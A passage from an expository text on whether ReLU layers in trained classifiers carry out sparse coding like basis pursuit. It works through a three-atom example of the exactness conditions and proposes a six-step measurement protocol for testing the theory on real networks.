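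Li, Feng and Zhou's theorem shows what a network can do with weights they construct, but training on labels may produce very different ones. In a network that carries out basis pursuit, all the rounds for one code share a dictionary and need access to the same input. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for each layer, and its loss does not make the layers share a dictionary. Li, Feng and Zhou's experiments add a penalty on activations when training networks for image classification and segmentation. They test whether sparsity is useful, not whether the trained networks solve the coding problem.

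### Measurements that would test the theory

One can check whether a sparse code is exact by correlating the remainder, which is the input minus its reconstruction, with every atom. For non-negative codes, the correlation must equal the penalty λ for each active atom and be no larger than λ for each inactive one. In the three-atom example with a penalty of 0.1, the exact code leaves a remainder of (0.06, 0.08), whose correlations with the atoms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, as required. One ReLU step gives weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so all three atoms are active. The reconstruction is far too large, and the correlations are −0.44, −0.62 and −0.76 instead of the required 0.1.

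An experimenter could apply this to an ordinary trained classifier, layer by layer:

1. Fold batch normalisation into the weights, rescale each unit's weights to length 1 and count the negative biases. Where many biases are positive, the sparse-coding reading fails for those units before any further test.
2. Calculate the inner products between all pairs of atoms, at every shift for convolutional layers. Report their whole distribution as well as the maximum, and their signs for atoms that are often active together, since Murray and Tanner's argument depends on cancellation.
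3. Count the active units in each neighbourhood for many test images, and compare the counts with the bounds.
4. Run basis pursuit on each layer's actual input, with the layer's own weights as atoms and its biases as penalties, until the correlations meet the conditions above. Then compare the atoms it selects with the units that the ReLU layer turned on.
5. Feed the pursuit's code to the later layers without retraining them, and measure the accuracy.
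6. Repeat everything on an untrained copy with its biases set to give the same density.

The fourth step matters most because it doesn't depend on worst-case bounds. If the pursuit rebuilds the input from a few atoms and selects nearly the same units as the ReLU layer, and does both much better than in the untrained copy, the forward pass approximates a pursuit well, even where coherence is too high for the theorems to apply. If the pursuit rebuilds the input well from a few atoms but selects different units, the inputs have sparse codes that the forward pass doesn't find. If the pursuit needs a large share of the atoms to rebuild the input, the layer's weights are not a dictionary for sparse coding, even if few of its units are active.
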